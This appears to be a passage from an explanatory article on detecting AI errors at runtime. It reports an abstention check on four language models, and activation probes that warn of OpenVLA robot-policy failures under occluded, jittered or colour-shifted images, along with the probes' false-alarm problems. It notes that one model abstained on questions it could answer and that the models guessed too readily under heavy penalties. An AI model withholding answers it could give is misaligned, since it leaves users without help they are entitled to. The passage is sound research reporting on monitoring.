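| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

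The check removed between a third and about two-thirds of the errors. Between 66% and 81% of the answers it withheld were wrong. It still lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Errors remained on 9% to 20% of the questions, mostly where the model classified its two answers as consistent, which is the same weakness semantic entropy has.

The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when they told it to guess, so it had earlier abstained on some questions it could answer. With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried.

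The models did not abstain enough when errors carried large penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by never answering. Instructions alone are therefore a poor substitute for a runtime check in high-stakes uses. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not equalise costs, so the table does not rank the models fairly. The developers have since released newer models.

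### Early warning signals in OpenVLA

A robot policy is a model that chooses a robot's actions. OpenVLA, for example, is a 7-billion-parameter policy that converts camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The case for detecting errors instead of unfamiliar inputs also applies to robot policies, and the check has to predict a failure while the robot can still recover.

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, looked for signs of approaching failure in the policy's activations. They used five simulated object-handling tasks with 20 attempts each, or 100 attempts per condition, and altered only the images that the policy received:

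- Occlusion covered part of the image with a black rectangle.
- Camera jitter shifted the image and filled the exposed edges with black.
- Colour shift changed the strength of the red, green and blue channels.

The policy succeeded in 57 attempts with normal images and 17 with occlusion. Oddly, it failed 43 times with normal images but never with colour shift. The runs may have differed in some other way. Because the colour-shift test produced no failures, it can't be used to measure how well failures are detected.

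At each step, they recorded activations from one of three layers (8, 10 or 16 of 32). They trained a logistic probe to separate steps shortly before a failure from earlier steps. For comparison, they tested a simpler activation score based on the difference between the average activations of failed and successful attempts. A third score, action disagreement, measured how much the robot's chosen action changed when they slightly altered the image.

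The table shows how well the scores picked out the last 15 steps before failure in failed attempts:

| Score | Images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, layer 16 | Occlusion | 0.972 |
| Probe, layer 8 | Occlusion | 0.952 |
| Probe, layer 10 | Occlusion | 0.801 |
| Difference of averages, layer 16 | Occlusion | 0.654 |
| Action disagreement | Occlusion | 0.496 |
| Probe, layer 16, trained on occlusion | Camera jitter | 0.689 |

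The probe was excellent on occlusion and much weaker on camera jitter, which it was not trained on. It still did better than chance on jitter, so it had probably learned more than what a black rectangle looks like.

### Why the ranking did not make a usable alarm

To turn the probe's score into an alarm, Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on normal images. A warning started after two consecutive steps above the threshold, lasted three steps and could not restart for another five. With these settings, the layer 16 probe raised an average of 3.32 warnings per attempt on normal images.

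A small error rate per step adds up over a long attempt. The warnings covered 2.63% of steps, which implies about 380 steps per attempt. A 95th-percentile threshold flags 5% of those, or 19 steps. Some warnings may have been justified, because the policy often fails on normal images too. But if 43% of attempts failed and each failure justified one warning, that would explain only about 0.4 of the 3.3 warnings per attempt. Getting down to one warning in ten attempts would require a 33-fold reduction, and a threshold strict enough to achieve that would probably miss more failures.

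Few steps come just before a failure, so the base-rate problem applies here too. The area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects the share of flags that are correct, was only 0.352 for the same probe and 0.062 on camera jitter.

The warnings also came at the wrong time. In a run with occlusion where the robot paused during each warning, the layer 16 probe gave about ten warnings per attempt, with a lead time of 182 steps before the recorded failure, although its training had targeted the last 20 steps. An early warning leaves time to act, as the Tesla investigation shows, but an operator who gets ten warnings per attempt has little reason to trust any of them.

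The AUROC of 0.972 is probably too high as well, for several reasons:

- The test attempts used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed as the training attempts, so the probe may have recognised particular scenes.
- Software recorded the time of each failure using simple rules, such as 25 steps with little progress towards the target, and nobody checked these times by hand.
- If no rule applied, the software recorded the failure at the time limit. The steps before failure were then the last in the attempt, and a probe that responded only to how far the attempt had progressed could have ranked them well.

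Mahato and Ren describe their result as retrospective, not as a prediction on new attempts. They recommend testing with new starting positions and seeds, setting the threshold on separate normal runs, and measuring false alarms, missed failures and usable warning time. They also recommend comparing the probe with a check that uses only the images, because their experiment doesn't show that the activations add any information beyond the images.

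A working alarm would also need a fallback. The researchers tried pausing, repeating the last action and ending the attempt, none of which corrects the robot's mistake. They suggest passing the score to a separate supervisor that can ask a person for help or switch to a tested stopping procedure, but they have not built one.
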